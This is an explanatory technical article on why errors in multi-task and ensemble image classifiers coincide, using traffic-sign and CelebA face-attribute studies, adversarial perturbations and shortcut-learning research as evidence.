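# Correlated errors across tasks in multi-task and ensemble vision networks

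## What it means for two vision tasks to fail together

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label. Many vision systems return several labels at once. For example, a camera in a car may report the colour, shape and wording of the same road sign. Other systems use several classifiers for the same task and combine their answers. Part of the appeal of both designs is that when one output is wrong, another may still be right. *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (Mao, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a driving model that classifies objects and also estimates depth. If an attacker fools the model on either task, the other can still prevent an accident.

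Having several outputs protects against errors only if they fail on different images. Often their errors are correlated, meaning that they fail on the same images more often than their separate error rates would predict. One possible cause is the training data. Features that always appear together, such as the octagonal outline and red colour of a stop sign, can become linked inside a network, so that whatever disrupts one output also disrupts the other. There are other possible causes, and we can't distinguish them by counting joint failures alone.

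### One stop sign, three arrangements

A US stop sign is a red octagon with the word STOP in white letters. *Accelerating Road Sign Ground Truth Construction with Knowledge Graph and Machine Learning* (Kim, Henson and colleagues, 2020) catalogues road signs by shape, colour, icon and text. A stop sign has a fixed shape, colour and text, and no icon. FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), the federal manual for US traffic signs, requires regulatory signs to follow standard shapes, colours and legends. A classifier trained on American street photographs therefore gets many examples of red octagons and hardly any of octagons in another colour.

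An attribute is a property that a classifier reports. Engineers who want all four attributes of the sign (colour, shape, symbol and text) can build one *multi-task network*. Its first and by far largest part, the backbone, turns the picture into a list of numbers called features. Four small final parts, the heads, each compute one attribute from the features. In the notation of Mao and colleagues, the answer for task c is D_c(F(x)), where x is the picture, F is the backbone and D_c is the head for that task. Training minimises a weighted sum of the four heads' losses (a loss is a number that grows as an answer gets worse), so all four tasks shape the same backbone. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained networks with exactly these four heads for *VISAT*, their traffic-sign dataset and benchmark.

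The alternative is to train a *separate network for each attribute*. Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2018), in *Facial Attributes*, trained forty networks, one for each of forty yes-or-no facial traits. With this approach, the colour network and the shape network share no layers or weights. They still share the training pictures, and usually the design, so they may have learned some of the same things.

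NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines *ensemble* learning as combining the predictions of multiple models to try to improve performance. In the simplest case, the models all do the same task. For example, three networks each name the sign, and a majority vote decides. An ensemble can also average the predictions or combine them with hand-written rules. Because these models answer the same question, we should expect some agreement in their errors. Such agreement is harder to explain between a colour head and a shape head, because their questions have different right answers.

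### Provoking errors on purpose

Good classifiers make few errors on ordinary pictures, so joint errors are slow to collect. Researchers therefore often provoke them with adversarial perturbations, which are changes to the pixels computed to make a model err. These changes are limited in size, usually by a cap on how much any single pixel's value may change, so that the picture looks nearly the same to a person.

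The standard way to compute one is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write a step of it in this form:

x_next = Π( x_now + α · sign(∇L) )

Here L is the loss. Its gradient ∇L gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a small change would make the answer worse. The attacker keeps only the sign of the gradient (brighter or darker), moves every pixel by a small step α in that direction, and then applies Π, which brings any pixel that has moved beyond the limit back to it. The attacker then recomputes the gradient at the new picture and repeats the process. An older method, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel by the full limit in a single step. PGD is stronger because it adjusts to changes in the gradient along the way. Yu and colleagues used a limit of 0.2, a step of 0.01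 and 20 steps, so a pixel that moves the same way every time just reaches the limit.

Mądry and colleagues tested how much PGD's result depends on where the search starts. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjecture that no other method relying on gradients alone will do much better. That is the main reason PGD became the usual test of robustness, though the experiment cannot exclude a rare, much worse perturbation that gradients fail to find.

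PGD in this form requires access to the model's internals. NIST calls an attack "white-box" when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and "black-box" when the attacker has little or none. An attacker without this access can compute the perturbation on a substitute model and try it on the real one. If it works there too, the perturbation *transfers*. Transfer between two models is a kind of joint failure, and it is the main thing to measure for separate networks and ensembles.

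When a network has several heads, the attacker must also choose which task's loss to raise. In a single-task attack, the formula includes the loss for one task, such as colour, and leaves out the losses for shape, symbol and text. Any rise in those three error rates is therefore a side effect, which makes the attack useful as a probe. A multitask attack raises the combined loss of all the tasks.

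In most of the literature, a "targeted" attack aims at one chosen wrong class, for instance making the colour head report blue and white when the sign is red and white. A single-task attack on colour succeeds with any wrong colour. Mao and colleagues use untargeted attacks throughout, on the ground that they are harder to defend against. For yes-or-no attributes such as Goatee, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same, since there is only one wrong answer. Yu and colleagues use "targeted" differently, to refer to the task under attack.

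### Counting joint failures

Take two outputs and a set of test images. For each image, write 1 if an output is wrong and 0 if it is right. These two columns of ones and zeros are the error indicators, and the error correlation ρ is the ordinary correlation coefficient between them. If the outputs are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the covariance of the indicators is P(both wrong) − p₁p₂, and their standard deviations are √(p₁(1−p₁)) and √(p₂(1−p₂)). Rearranging gives

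P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √( p₁(1−p₁) · p₂(1−p₂) )

The first term is the rate of joint failure if errors are independent, and the second is the excess. If both outputs have a 10% error rate and their errors are independent, they fail together on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of images. If ρ = 0.5, the excess is 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points, and they fail together on 5.5%. The chance that the shape answer is wrong when the colour answer is wrong is then 55%, compared with 10% under independence. Each output's accuracy is the same in both cases, so a test that scores each one alone would show no difference.

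ρ counts an image as a joint failure whenever both outputs are wrong, even if they are wrong in different ways, and that difference can matter when models vote. ρ also cannot always reach 1. If one output errs on 4% of images and another on 11%, they can fail together on at most 4%, which limits ρ to roughly 0.58. Heavy attacks also make joint failure look more informative than it is: two outputs that are each wrong on 99% of the perturbed images will both be wrong on about 98% of them even if their errors are uncorrelated. In that case, ρ does not explain why errors spread from one task to the other, raising the second error rate when the attacker targeted only the first.

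A positive ρ on ordinary pictures does not show a link between the models either, because some images can be harder than others for both. Suppose that half the test images are sharp and half are murky, that each output errs on 2% of the sharp ones and 18% of the murky ones, and that the two outputs err independently within each half. Each output's overall error rate is again 10%. Both outputs fail on 0.02² = 0.04% of the sharp images and 0.18² = 3.24% of the murky ones, or 1.64% of the whole set. That is nearly two-thirds more than the 1% that independence across the whole set would predict, and it corresponds to a ρ of about 0.07, even though no feature, layer or training picture connects the outputs in this example.

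Shared difficulty alone can produce correlations much larger than a ρ of 0.07. Suppose 2 images in 11 are hard enough that each output errs on 55% of them, and neither output ever errs on the rest. If the errors on the hard images are independent, the overall error rate is still 10%, but ρ is 0.5. A correlation of any size therefore counts as evidence about the inside of a network only after a comparison among images of similar difficulty, or an intervention.

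Correlation also sets a limit on what more models can buy. Let M quantities, say the scores of M networks for "this is a stop sign", each have variance σ², and let every pair have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

σ² · (1 + (M−1)ρ) / M

If the errors of M models each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/M. With ρ = 0 this is σ²/M, which approaches zero as models are added. With positive ρ, it never falls below ρσ². With ρ = 0.5, four models reduce the variance only to 0.625σ² and a hundred models to 0.505σ², about the same as two independent models.

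A similar expression appears in the theory of adversarial attacks. Mao and colleagues measure a network's vulnerability by the size of its loss gradient, since a small change in the pixels can raise the loss more when the gradient is large. When an attacker targets M tasks at once, the gradient that matters is the average of the M tasks' gradients, which partly cancel where they point in different directions. If all pairs of gradients are equally correlated, their theorem implies that vulnerability is proportional to √((1+(M−1)ρ)/M), the square root of the factor above. The theorem assumes that the gradients have mean zero and a common distribution, and its ρ is a correlation between gradients, not between errors. It applies to attacks on all the tasks together and doesn't cover attacks on a single task, where no gradients are averaged.

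### Four explanations

Suppose now that a single-task attack on the colour head of a sign classifier also ruins its shape answers. What connects the two?

The shape answer may have depended on colour all along. In training, red appeared with octagons, so redness was usable evidence of an octagon, and nothing indicated to the network that a shape label refers only to outline. This is unintended dependence, in which an output relies on a cue that accompanied it in training but is not part of its definition. The literature usually calls this "spurious correlation", which Yu and colleagues describe as reliance on unintended and unrelated cues in place of the desired attributes. It does not require shared layers, since a separate shape network trained on the same photographs could also come to depend on redness. The natural test is to recolour the sign without changing its outline and check whether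 the shape answer stays the same.

Shared layers alone can also make tasks fail together. Each head's only input is the backbone's features, so an attacker who wants to change the colour prediction has to change those features, and every other head then receives the changed features. The shape head may combine the features quite differently, in which case its output changes little. But the attack's objective has no term that keeps the shape prediction unchanged, and a large enough change in the features is likely to affect it too. This could happen even in a network whose training data had every shape in every colour and where colour gave no information about shape.

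The third candidate is general image damage, which doesn't depend on what the network has linked. A perturbation that disturbs the pixels enough destroys information that every task needs, much like the murkiness of the pictures in the example above. Fog, heavy blur and sensor noise do the same without an attacker. Yu and colleagues added plain image noise, not aimed at any head, to their traffic signs. In the two multi-task networks whose backbones they had fine-tuned on signs, all four heads got worse, by between 4 and 35 percentage points on average. A perturbation aimed at colour presumably does some of this general damage too, in addition to its effect on colour.

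Two tasks can also fail together because their labels are logically linked. A goatee is a beard, so a face with a goatee cannot also have the attribute No Beard. If a perturbation makes a classifier report a goatee on a clean-shaven man, its No Beard answer should change too, or the two answers will contradict each other. Rozsa and colleagues found that 26% of the perturbed images that flipped their goatee network also flipped their separate No Beard network, although most perturbations in that experiment left the other attributes unchanged. The two networks share no layers, but both must detect hair on the chin. The entailment runs in only one direction, since a beard need not be a goatee. By contrast, stop signs are both red and octagonal because of a regulation, so a blue octagon involves no contradiction.

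These explanations can all be true of the same network, and each available control removes only one of them. Using a separate network for each attribute removes the shared layers but leaves the other causes. Training on images in which colour and shape vary independently removes the correlation that could make shape predictions depend on colour, but the shared backbone and the damage remain. One can identify entailment from the label definitions before running any experiment. Damage is harder to isolate. The obvious control is random noise of the same size as the attack, but Mądry and colleagues found that PGD perturbations raise the loss considerably more than a random point within the same limit does. If the shape head withstands the noise but fails under the colour attack, some of the difference may still be damage, because an attack can do more damage than random noise of the same size.

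## Shape, texture and colour: which cue a network learns when they always appear together

Suppose every octagon in a set of training pictures is red and nothing else in the set is. A network could identify every octagon correctly by checking only the outline or only the colour, so neither rule produces errors for training to correct. An ordinary test set can't separate the two rules either, because it is usually a random sample held out from the same pictures. Which rule the network learns therefore depends on something other than the labels, such as how large each cue is in the features or how easily the layers can extract it.

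### A shape head that follows colour

A model with two numbers per picture shows how this can happen. Let the shape cue have size 1 and the colour cue size 2. A stop sign gives (1, 2) and every other sign gives (−1, −2). The shape head computes the score w₁ × shape + w₂ × colour and answers "octagon" if the score is positive. If training aims for a score of k on octagons and −k on everything else, the weights have to meet only one condition:

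w₁ + 2w₂ = k

The loss is zero with weights (k, 0), which use only shape, with (0, k/2), which use only colour, and with infinitely many mixtures of the two.

Gradient descent, the usual training method, arrives at one particular mixture. Every training picture is (1, 2) or its negative, so every update changes the weights by some multiple of (1, 2). Weights that start at zero therefore stay on the line through (1, 2), and only one point on that line meets the condition:

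w = (k/5)(1, 2)

This weighting has the smallest norm, meaning the smallest w₁² + w₂², of all those that fit the data. On a stop sign, shape contributes k/5 to the score and colour 4k/5. Colour contributes four times as much because its cue is twice as large and gets twice the weight.

A blue octagon is (1, −2). Its score is k/5 − 4k/5 = −0.6k, so the head classifies it as not an octagon. A red triangle, (−1, 2), scores +0.6k, so the head classifies it as an octagon. The head classifies by colour whenever the two cues disagree, even though the labels were for shape.

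A colour head trained on the same pictures learns the same weights, because its labels match the shape labels on every picture. It correctly classifies the blue octagon as "not red", so only the shape head is wrong. But if an adversarial perturbation lowers the colour cue of an ordinary stop sign from 2 to just below −0.5, both scores turn negative, and both heads are wrong about a sign that still looks like a red octagon to a person. Any perturbation that flips one head's output also flips the other's. The same holds for two separate networks that extract the cues at these sizes.

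Exceptions in the training data reduce the network's dependence on colour, but slowly. A single blue octagon with the right label adds the condition w₁ − 2w₂ = k, and the only weights that meet both conditions are (k, 0), which ignore colour. If 1% of the pictures have the colour cue reversed, however, gradient descent on the squared error removes the last of the dependence on colour about 150 times more slowly than it fits the common pictures. Training that stops early will leave much of the dependence in place. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) reports a consistent result from an experiment with real networks. When a low-level and a high-level cue were equally present, the network used the low-level one. It began to use the high-level cue as well once the low-level cue was sometimes false.

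### The Trifeature images

This example assumes the sizes 1 and 2. To find out which cues dominate in real networks, Hermann and Lampinen (2020, *What shapes feature representations?*) built a set of images in which they controlled how often two attributes appeared together. Their Trifeature set has ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, with 100 versions of each combination, for a total of 100,000 images. Each image shows one object at a random position, rotated by up to 45 degrees.

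To correlate shape with colour, they paired each shape with a colour at random, such as triangles with red, and then set the probability that a triangle is red. At 0.1, the two attributes are uncorrelated, because there are ten colours. At 0.5, half the triangles are red and the rest are divided evenly among the other nine colours. At 1, all triangles are red. They trained AlexNet and the deeper ResNet-50, both convolutional networks (networks that apply the same small filters across the whole picture), on 4,900 such images at a time.

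Hermann and Lampinen then froze each trained network and trained a decoder, a single linear layer, to identify the shape, texture or colour from the activations at one of the upper layers. In AlexNet they decoded from the end of the convolutional part and from the two fully connected layers after it. In ResNet-50 they decoded from just before and just after the final pooling step, which averages the features over the image. They used images with uncorrelated attributes for the decoders, since otherwise a decoder could have scored well on shape by using colour.

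Before training, with random weights, all three attributes were decodable above the chance level of 14.3%. Colour was perfectly decodable from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and from ResNet-50, followed by shape and then texture. After training on images in which shape and colour both determined the label, colour was still almost perfectly decodable from AlexNet, but shape was much less so. At two of AlexNet's three layers, shape was even less decodable than before training, although it predicted every label correctly. When shape and texture both determined the label, shape was more decodable than texture. In both networks, the order was the same as before training.

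These networks gave one answer per picture, whereas a sign classifier may have separate heads for shape and colour. But if each shape always appears with its own colour, the two sets of labels contain the same information, so adding the second head does not train the backbone to represent shape and colour separately. In the linear example, the shape cue reached the head intact but got too little weight, which retraining the head could correct. The result for these networks is worse in one respect, because training had made some of the shape information harder to extract from the layers below the head.

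A weaker correlation had much less effect. When one attribute determined the label and a second only tended to match it, the second was generally no more decodable than before training, and often less. Raising the probability of a match changed this little until 0.9, when the second attribute became slightly more decodable than in the untrained network. Nearly all real stop signs are red, so they belong at the top of this range.

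### When the easier cue is the less reliable one

A network may rely on an easy cue even when a more difficult one predicts the label more reliably. Hermann and Lampinen showed this using strings of 32 zeros and ones instead of images. One half of each string contained an easy cue, which a single linear layer can extract. The other half contained a difficult cue, an exclusive-or, which depends on whether two inputs differ and needs more than one layer. The difficult cue matched the label 90% of the time, while the easy cue's reliability varied from 50% to 100%. To see which cue a small five-layer network was using, they tested it on each cue with the other made uninformative. Even when the easy cue matched the label only 80% of the time, the network relied on it more than on the difficult one. When the network favoured the easy cue, even nonlinear decoders recovered the difficult cue poorly.

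The experiment used strings of bits, so it doesn't establish that in pictures a colour that is right 80% of the time would beat a shape that is right 90% of the time. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) studied images in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They distinguish a cue's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it. In one experiment, each picture contained a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the class. When the circle was sufficiently larger, a ResNet-18 relied on its colour more than the statistically best classifier would, even if the square's colour was more predictive. In another, they trained networks to classify birds in photographs whose backgrounds also indicated the class. The more predictive the background, the more errors the networks made on birds shown against the wrong background.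 Accuracy on those birds rose when the researchers removed the background's colour or reduced its area.

Their theory also covers linear networks. Under one theorem, a linear network weights equally predictive cues in proportion to their size, as in the stop-sign example. Another theorem classes linear networks as unbiased. This is compatible with the first, because "unbiased" here means that rescaling a cue changes the learned function by no more than a constant factor, and in the linear case the data allow only one function up to scale. In their experiments, each cue also varied on its own, so there was a best weighting for a linear model to find. In the stop-sign example the cues never vary separately, so their sizes determine the weighting. Networks with nonlinear units favoured the more available cue even when the cues did vary separately, and deeper networks favoured it more strongly.

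Relying on such cues can be a form of *shortcut learning*. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In its simplest example, a network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons are in the other two corners. The network does very well on new pictures of the same kind, but falls to random guessing when the positions change. Position, shape and the number of white pixels would all have worked on the original pictures, so no test on similar pictures can reveal which one the network used. This network was fully connected. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network's design rules out the position shortcut, so the choice of architecture can remove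 some dependences.

A related idea, *simplicity bias*, concerns which shortcut a network is likely to take. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) describe it as the tendency of gradient descent to form a simple decision boundary before a more robust, complex one, and credit the idea to Shah and colleagues.

### Two tasks, one set of features

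Hermann and Lampinen also trained networks to output the easy and the difficult cue in the bit strings at the same time. To compare two networks, they measured how different each network's activations were for every pair of inputs, then correlated the two resulting tables. By this measure, a network trained to output both cues closely resembled one trained to output only the easy cue.

Later experiments suggest that the difficult task had not become dependent on the easy one. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks on an easy and a hard task with statistically independent labels, until the networks did both almost perfectly on new data. The easy feature still dominated the activations. *Representation biases*, a review of these results by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports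 that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance just below the output, and the hard feature for about 5%. A similarity score computed from such activations mostly reflects the easy feature, so two networks can score as similar even when they compute different things.

In 2024, Lampinen and colleagues also tested more directly whether the tasks were linked, by shifting a small network's activations along the direction that encoded the easy feature. These shifts could flip every easy answer without changing any hard ones. Shifts along the hard feature's direction flipped only the hard answers, unless the shifts were extremely large. So two tasks can share a layer and remain separable, at least when their labels were independent in training. This is some evidence that a shared backbone doesn't by itself make heads fail together. The evidence is limited because the researchers chose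 directions that isolated one feature, and a pixel perturbation that raises one task's loss need not follow such a direction. The hard answers also flipped under much smaller shifts than the easy ones, so a disturbance aimed at neither task might damage the harder one first.

How similar separately trained networks become also depends on the attribute they learn. In the Trifeature experiments, the similarity between two networks trained on shape averaged 0.624, compared with 0.408 for two trained on texture, the harder attribute. If similar features lead to similar errors, which these experiments did not test, using separate networks would protect less against shared errors on easy attributes than on hard ones.

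### How far colour's lead extends

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) also found that, when several cues in simple drawn shapes predicted the label equally well, every architecture in the study used colour far more than any other cue. When only a cue other than colour was informative, a fully connected network and a vision transformer (which processes a picture as a sequence of patches) scored 33.3%, the same as guessing among three classes. A small ResNet also learned to use scale, shape and orientation to some extent. When the experimenters left colour out, the networks relied most on scale.

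The order is less stable when a network has to report all the attributes. In 2024 Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to name the colour, texture and shape of an object at once, with the three varying independently. Colour dominated the features of plain convolutional networks. Shape dominated in ResNets, which have extra connections that carry a layer's input past it, although they still learned colour fastest. With three objects in the picture and a different set of questions, both kinds of network represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. These results describe what the features contain and don't show which cue an answer relies on, but they do rule out a fixed ranking with colour always at the top.

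Wolff and Wolff offer a simpler account, in which a cue's advantage comes from the number of pixels it covers. They trained a ResNet-18 on pictures that each combined two features from a set of ten colours, shapes and textures, then tested it on pictures whose two features indicated different classes. The network favoured the features that covered the most pixels. When they swapped the sizes of the large and small features, the ranking reversed, and when they matched the sizes, they found no preference for colour, shape or texture. A feature ranked lower if its hue varied or it overlapped with another feature. On this account, a network should favour colour on a stop sign, because red covers most of the face and the outline is only its edge.

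The same argument weakened a well-known finding about networks trained on photographs. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) reviews tests in which researchers combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People went almost entirely by shape. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, classified by texture in 57.1% to 82.8% of cases, depending on the architecture. Wolff and Wolff noticed that the texture filled the whole picture, including the background. Their ResNet-50 classified by texture in 78.6% of cases with the original pictures, 33.7% with the background masked, and 12.3% when the object was also reduced to half size.

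In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained, instead of putting cues in conflict. To disrupt local shape, they cut each picture into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces. To weaken texture, they applied a smoothing filter that mostly preserves edges, and to remove colour, they converted the picture to grey. The table gives the remaining accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original pictures, for a selection of their models and for twenty people.

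| | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | 22 | 76 | 86 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 76 | 95 | 98 |
| People | 76 | 98 | 100 |

None of these models depended much on colour. The two rows for ResNet-50 show that the training method can change how much a model relies on a cue, even with the same architecture. CLIP, trained on images paired with text, came closest to people.

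This limits the Trifeature result, but it doesn't carry over directly to traffic signs. The test categories included aeroplanes, knives and ovens, which have no fixed colour. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on medical images, where colour is often diagnostic, removing colour substantially reduced accuracy on most of the datasets. Signs have regulated colours, so in this respect they are more like the medical images.

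Removing a cue can also miss a dependence that reversing it would expose. In the linear example, a grey octagon is (1, 0) and correctly scores +0.2k, so a head that takes four fifths of its score from colour would pass a greyscale test perfectly but fail on every blue octagon. Recoloured signs would reveal this, as would images with otherwise impossible combinations of attributes. Burgert and colleagues also tried shuffling the colour channels, which is closer to recolouring, and found broadly similar patterns across their datasets.

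### A sign reader that accepted any colour

At least one commercial product appears not to have depended on colour. In *MobilBye*, Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) tested the Mobileye 630 PRO, a driver-assistance unit that reads traffic signs through a windscreen camera and shows them on a small display. They projected speed-limit signs onto a white screen and drove past at about 25 km/h. The unit recognised the sign in every colour scheme they tried, including black and white. It did not recognise the sign when they changed its outline to a triangle, rectangle, pentagon, hexagon, star, arrow or irregular polygon.

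The unit distinguished between numbers, though loosely. It displayed 60 for a projected 69 and 80 for an 88, and did not respond to a 43. Nassi and colleagues' conclusion that it uses only a sign's shape is therefore too strong. They tested only projected speed-limit signs, and they don't report how many colour schemes they tried or establish why colour made no difference. The camera or an early processing step may have discarded colour, or the classifier may have learned to disregard it.

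Whichever of these explanations is right, the system read speed-limit signs without needing their standard colours. The consistent colouring of real signs therefore does not inevitably make a system link colour to the other attributes. The unit's reading of the number still depended on the sign's outline, and it displayed no speed limit when the same number appeared inside the wrong one.

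## Forty face attributes: separate networks compared with one shared network

To measure how much shared layers contribute to joint failure, researchers need two systems that do the same tasks on the same pictures, one with a shared backbone and one without. Rozsa and colleagues made this comparison by attacking forty separate networks and one shared network on the same 1,000 face photographs and recording which other attributes changed along with the targeted one.

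### Two systems trained on the same faces

The pictures came from CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of about 10,000 celebrities, with yes-or-no labels for forty attributes such as Goatee, Smiling and Wearing Hat. Each separate network was a 16-layer VGG, a standard convolutional design, with a single output. The shared network, MOON ("mixed objective optimization network"; Rudd, Günther and Boult, 2016), used the same design but with forty outputs. Its heads are tiny because the forty attributes share every layer except the last.

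In both systems the label is +1 for yes and −1 for no, and a positive score counts as a yes. Training reduces the squared difference between score and label, and MOON sums these squared differences over all forty attributes.

The two systems are about equally accurate. MOON gets 9.06% of the test answers wrong and the separate networks 9.20%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Rudd and colleagues originally reported a wider gap, with 9.78% for the separate networks, but they trained those networks for only about two passes through the data. Always giving the more common answer would get only 19.96% wrong, because many of the attributes are rare.

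The two accuracies are further apart on the 1,000 attacked pictures, which came from the training set. MOON answered 93.2% of the questions about them correctly, compared with 90.5% for the separate networks.

### How the attack changes one attribute

Rozsa and colleagues call their attack the *fast flipping attribute* method, or FFA. Let f_j(x) be the score for attribute j on picture x, and let x₀ be the original picture. To flip attribute i, FFA sets a target for every score. The target for attribute i is zero, the boundary between yes and no. The target for every other attribute is the score it already has:

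t_i = 0, and t_j = f_j(x₀) for every other j

FFA then changes the picture in the direction that most quickly reduces

E(x) = ½ Σ_j ( f_j(x) − t_j )²

E is smallest when attribute i is on the boundary and the other thirty-nine scores haven't moved, so the formula appears to protect the other attributes. At the first step it gives them no protection. The gradient of E is

∇E(x) = Σ_j ( f_j(x) − t_j ) ∇f_j(x)

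and at the original picture f_j(x₀) equals t_j for every attribute except i. Thirty-nine of the forty terms are zero. What remains is f_i(x₀)∇f_i(x₀), the gradient for attribute i alone. A step in that direction may change the other scores considerably, and E penalises those changes only after they have happened.

The faster version of FFA computes the gradient only once, at the original picture. It then runs a line search in that direction, doubling the size of the change until attribute i flips and then searching for the smallest change that still flips it. The thirty-nine protective terms have no effect on the gradient at the original picture, so the method amounts to a single-task attack.

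The iterative version takes a small step, recomputes the loss and gradient for the new image, and repeats until the attribute flips. The protection could work here, but Rozsa and colleagues don't specify whether the thirty-nine targets stay at their original values. If they do, each term pulls its score back from the second step onwards, in proportion to how far the score has drifted. If the method resets the targets to the current scores at every step, the terms are always zero.

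In MOON, the iterative attacks changed related attributes more often than the line-search attacks did. This is expected if the targets were reset, and if they were not, the protection was weak. The evidence isn't decisive, because the iterative attacks also succeeded on more pictures, so the two rates were measured on different sets of faces.

Rozsa and colleagues counted a perturbed picture as adversarial only if its similarity to the original scored at least 0.95 on PASS, a measure that aligns the two pictures and compares their structure. A score of 1 means the pictures are identical. FFA has no fixed cap on how much a pixel's value may change.

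### Links between separate networks

Perturbations rarely carried over between the separate networks, with a few exceptions such as Goatee to No Beard, where 26% carried over. Perturbations computed for Chubby, Double Chin, Pale Skin and Young also affected the Attractive network. The networks share no layers, so these effects must come from the faces, the labels or the networks' common design.

The low rates are doubtful evidence that the forty networks had learned largely independent cues, because in the same experiments perturbations often failed even between two versions of one network trained on the same attribute. Rozsa and colleagues saved each network after two passes through the data, computed perturbations against that early version, and tried them on the fully trained version. On average, only a little over 30% still worked.

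FFA perturbations are therefore fragile, probably because the line search stops at the smallest change that crosses the boundary. The 26% rate from Goatee to No Beard is high compared with the rate of a little over 30% for the same attribute. A natural control would be to train a second Goatee network from scratch and measure how many perturbations carry over to it. Without that measurement, a low rate between two attributes may reflect weak perturbations as much as any difference in what the networks use.

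Perturbations from the early versions also transferred between attributes more often. About half of those computed against the early Pale Skin network flipped the fully trained Heavy Makeup network's answer. Both networks plausibly use the colour and evenness of the skin, although neither attribute determines the other, since a face can be pale without makeup.

### Links inside the shared network

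Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2016) predicted in *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?*, an earlier version of the work, that flipping one attribute in a shared network could also change correlated attributes. The later experiments on MOON confirmed this. More than 70% of the perturbations for Goatee, Mustache and Sideburns also flipped No Beard, though the reverse was not true. Attacks on Blurry, Chubby, Double Chin, Receding Hairline or Young also flipped Attractive in more than half the cases. Attacks on Bald, Chubby, Double Chin, Gray Hair or Receding Hairline often flipped Big Nose.

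The increase from 26% to over 70% for Goatee and No Beard overstates the effect of sharing layers. The 26% comes from line-search attacks, whereas Rozsa and colleagues give the 70% as an example from the stronger iterative attacks. With separate networks, a perturbation also has to carry over to a different network, while in MOON it only has to affect another output of the same network. Still, they report that attacks on MOON generally changed other attributes more often than attacks on separate networks did, so sharing layers probably accounts for some of the increase.

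These rates count changed answers, not added errors. For an attribute like Attractive, which MOON gets wrong on 18% of test pictures, some of the changes will have turned a wrong answer into a right one.

Five attributes (Bald, Blurry, Pale Skin, Wearing Hat and Wearing Necktie) did not change under attacks on any other attribute. This counts against general image damage as the main cause, since a perturbation that destroyed information everywhere should have harmed these too. But all five are rare, so if damage pushes a network towards its most common answer, the network will still answer "no hat", which is nearly always correct.

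### Goatee and No Beard

Goatee and No Beard are the clearest case of entailment among the linked pairs. *LogicNet* (2023) points out that CelebA's labels also treat a mustache as a kind of beard, which makes Mustache and No Beard a second case. The link between Sideburns and No Beard is more likely to be co-occurrence, because a man can have sideburns and shave his chin.

Entailment can explain why the effect runs mainly in one direction. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022) reports label counts for 10,136 CelebA pictures. No Beard was true for 81% of them and Goatee for 6%. Suppose that MOON's answers start out correct, that attacks succeed equally often on every kind of face, and that other answers change only when needed to avoid a contradiction.

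An attack on Goatee then usually adds a goatee to a clean-shaven face. The No Beard answer has to change on all of those faces, which are 81% of the total. An attack on No Beard usually adds a beard to the same clean-shaven faces, but the beard need not be a goatee, so the Goatee answer can stay the same. It has to change only if the face already had a goatee, as 6% do. Consistency alone therefore requires No Beard to change in 81% of attacks on Goatee, and Goatee to change in 6% of attacks on No Beard.

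However, MOON has no rule that forbids contradictions. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2023) note in *Logical Consistency and Greater Descriptive Power for Facial Hair Attribute Learning* that earlier classifiers could report a goatee and no beard on the same face. They found that measured accuracy dropped significantly when they required consistent answers. A network trained only on labels can learn entailment only as a very reliable co-occurrence. It cannot distinguish "goatees are beards" from "stop signs are red" if both hold in every training picture.

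Errors in CelebA's labels make even this conclusion less certain. Wu and colleagues judged 57.4% of the "goatee" labels they checked to be wrong, along with 39.2% of the labels that indicated a beard. Two people labelling the same 1,000 faces disagreed about Goatee only 16 times, so the errors come mostly from the dataset's labelling rather than from ambiguity about what a goatee is. MOON's Goatee output may therefore represent something broader than a goatee, such as dark hair or shadow around the mouth. If so, its overlap with No Beard comes partly from careless labelling.

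Contradictory answers make an attack easier to detect. If a perturbation causes the separate Goatee network to detect a goatee on a clean-shaven face but doesn't change the No Beard network's answer, the two answers conflict, which shows that something is wrong. In MOON, the shared network, the No Beard answer usually changed too, so the two wrong answers consistently described a bearded man.

### Chubby and Attractive

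Chubby and Attractive are unrelated in meaning, as are Gray Hair and Big Nose. Rozsa and colleagues suggest that the Big Nose prediction changes because noses grow with age and weight. That may explain why the labels occur together, but an attack on Gray Hair barely alters the image of the nose. If the Big Nose prediction changes anyway, the network has probably been using signs of age as evidence of nose size, which would be an unintended dependence.

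It is harder to say whether a cue for Attractive is unintended, because the attribute has no agreed definition. The two people who labelled 1,000 faces for Wu and colleagues disagreed about it on 377 of them. If CelebA's labellers tended to call thin, young faces attractive, thinness and youth are part of what the label means in this dataset, however objectionable that is, and MOON would be reproducing the labellers' standard accurately.

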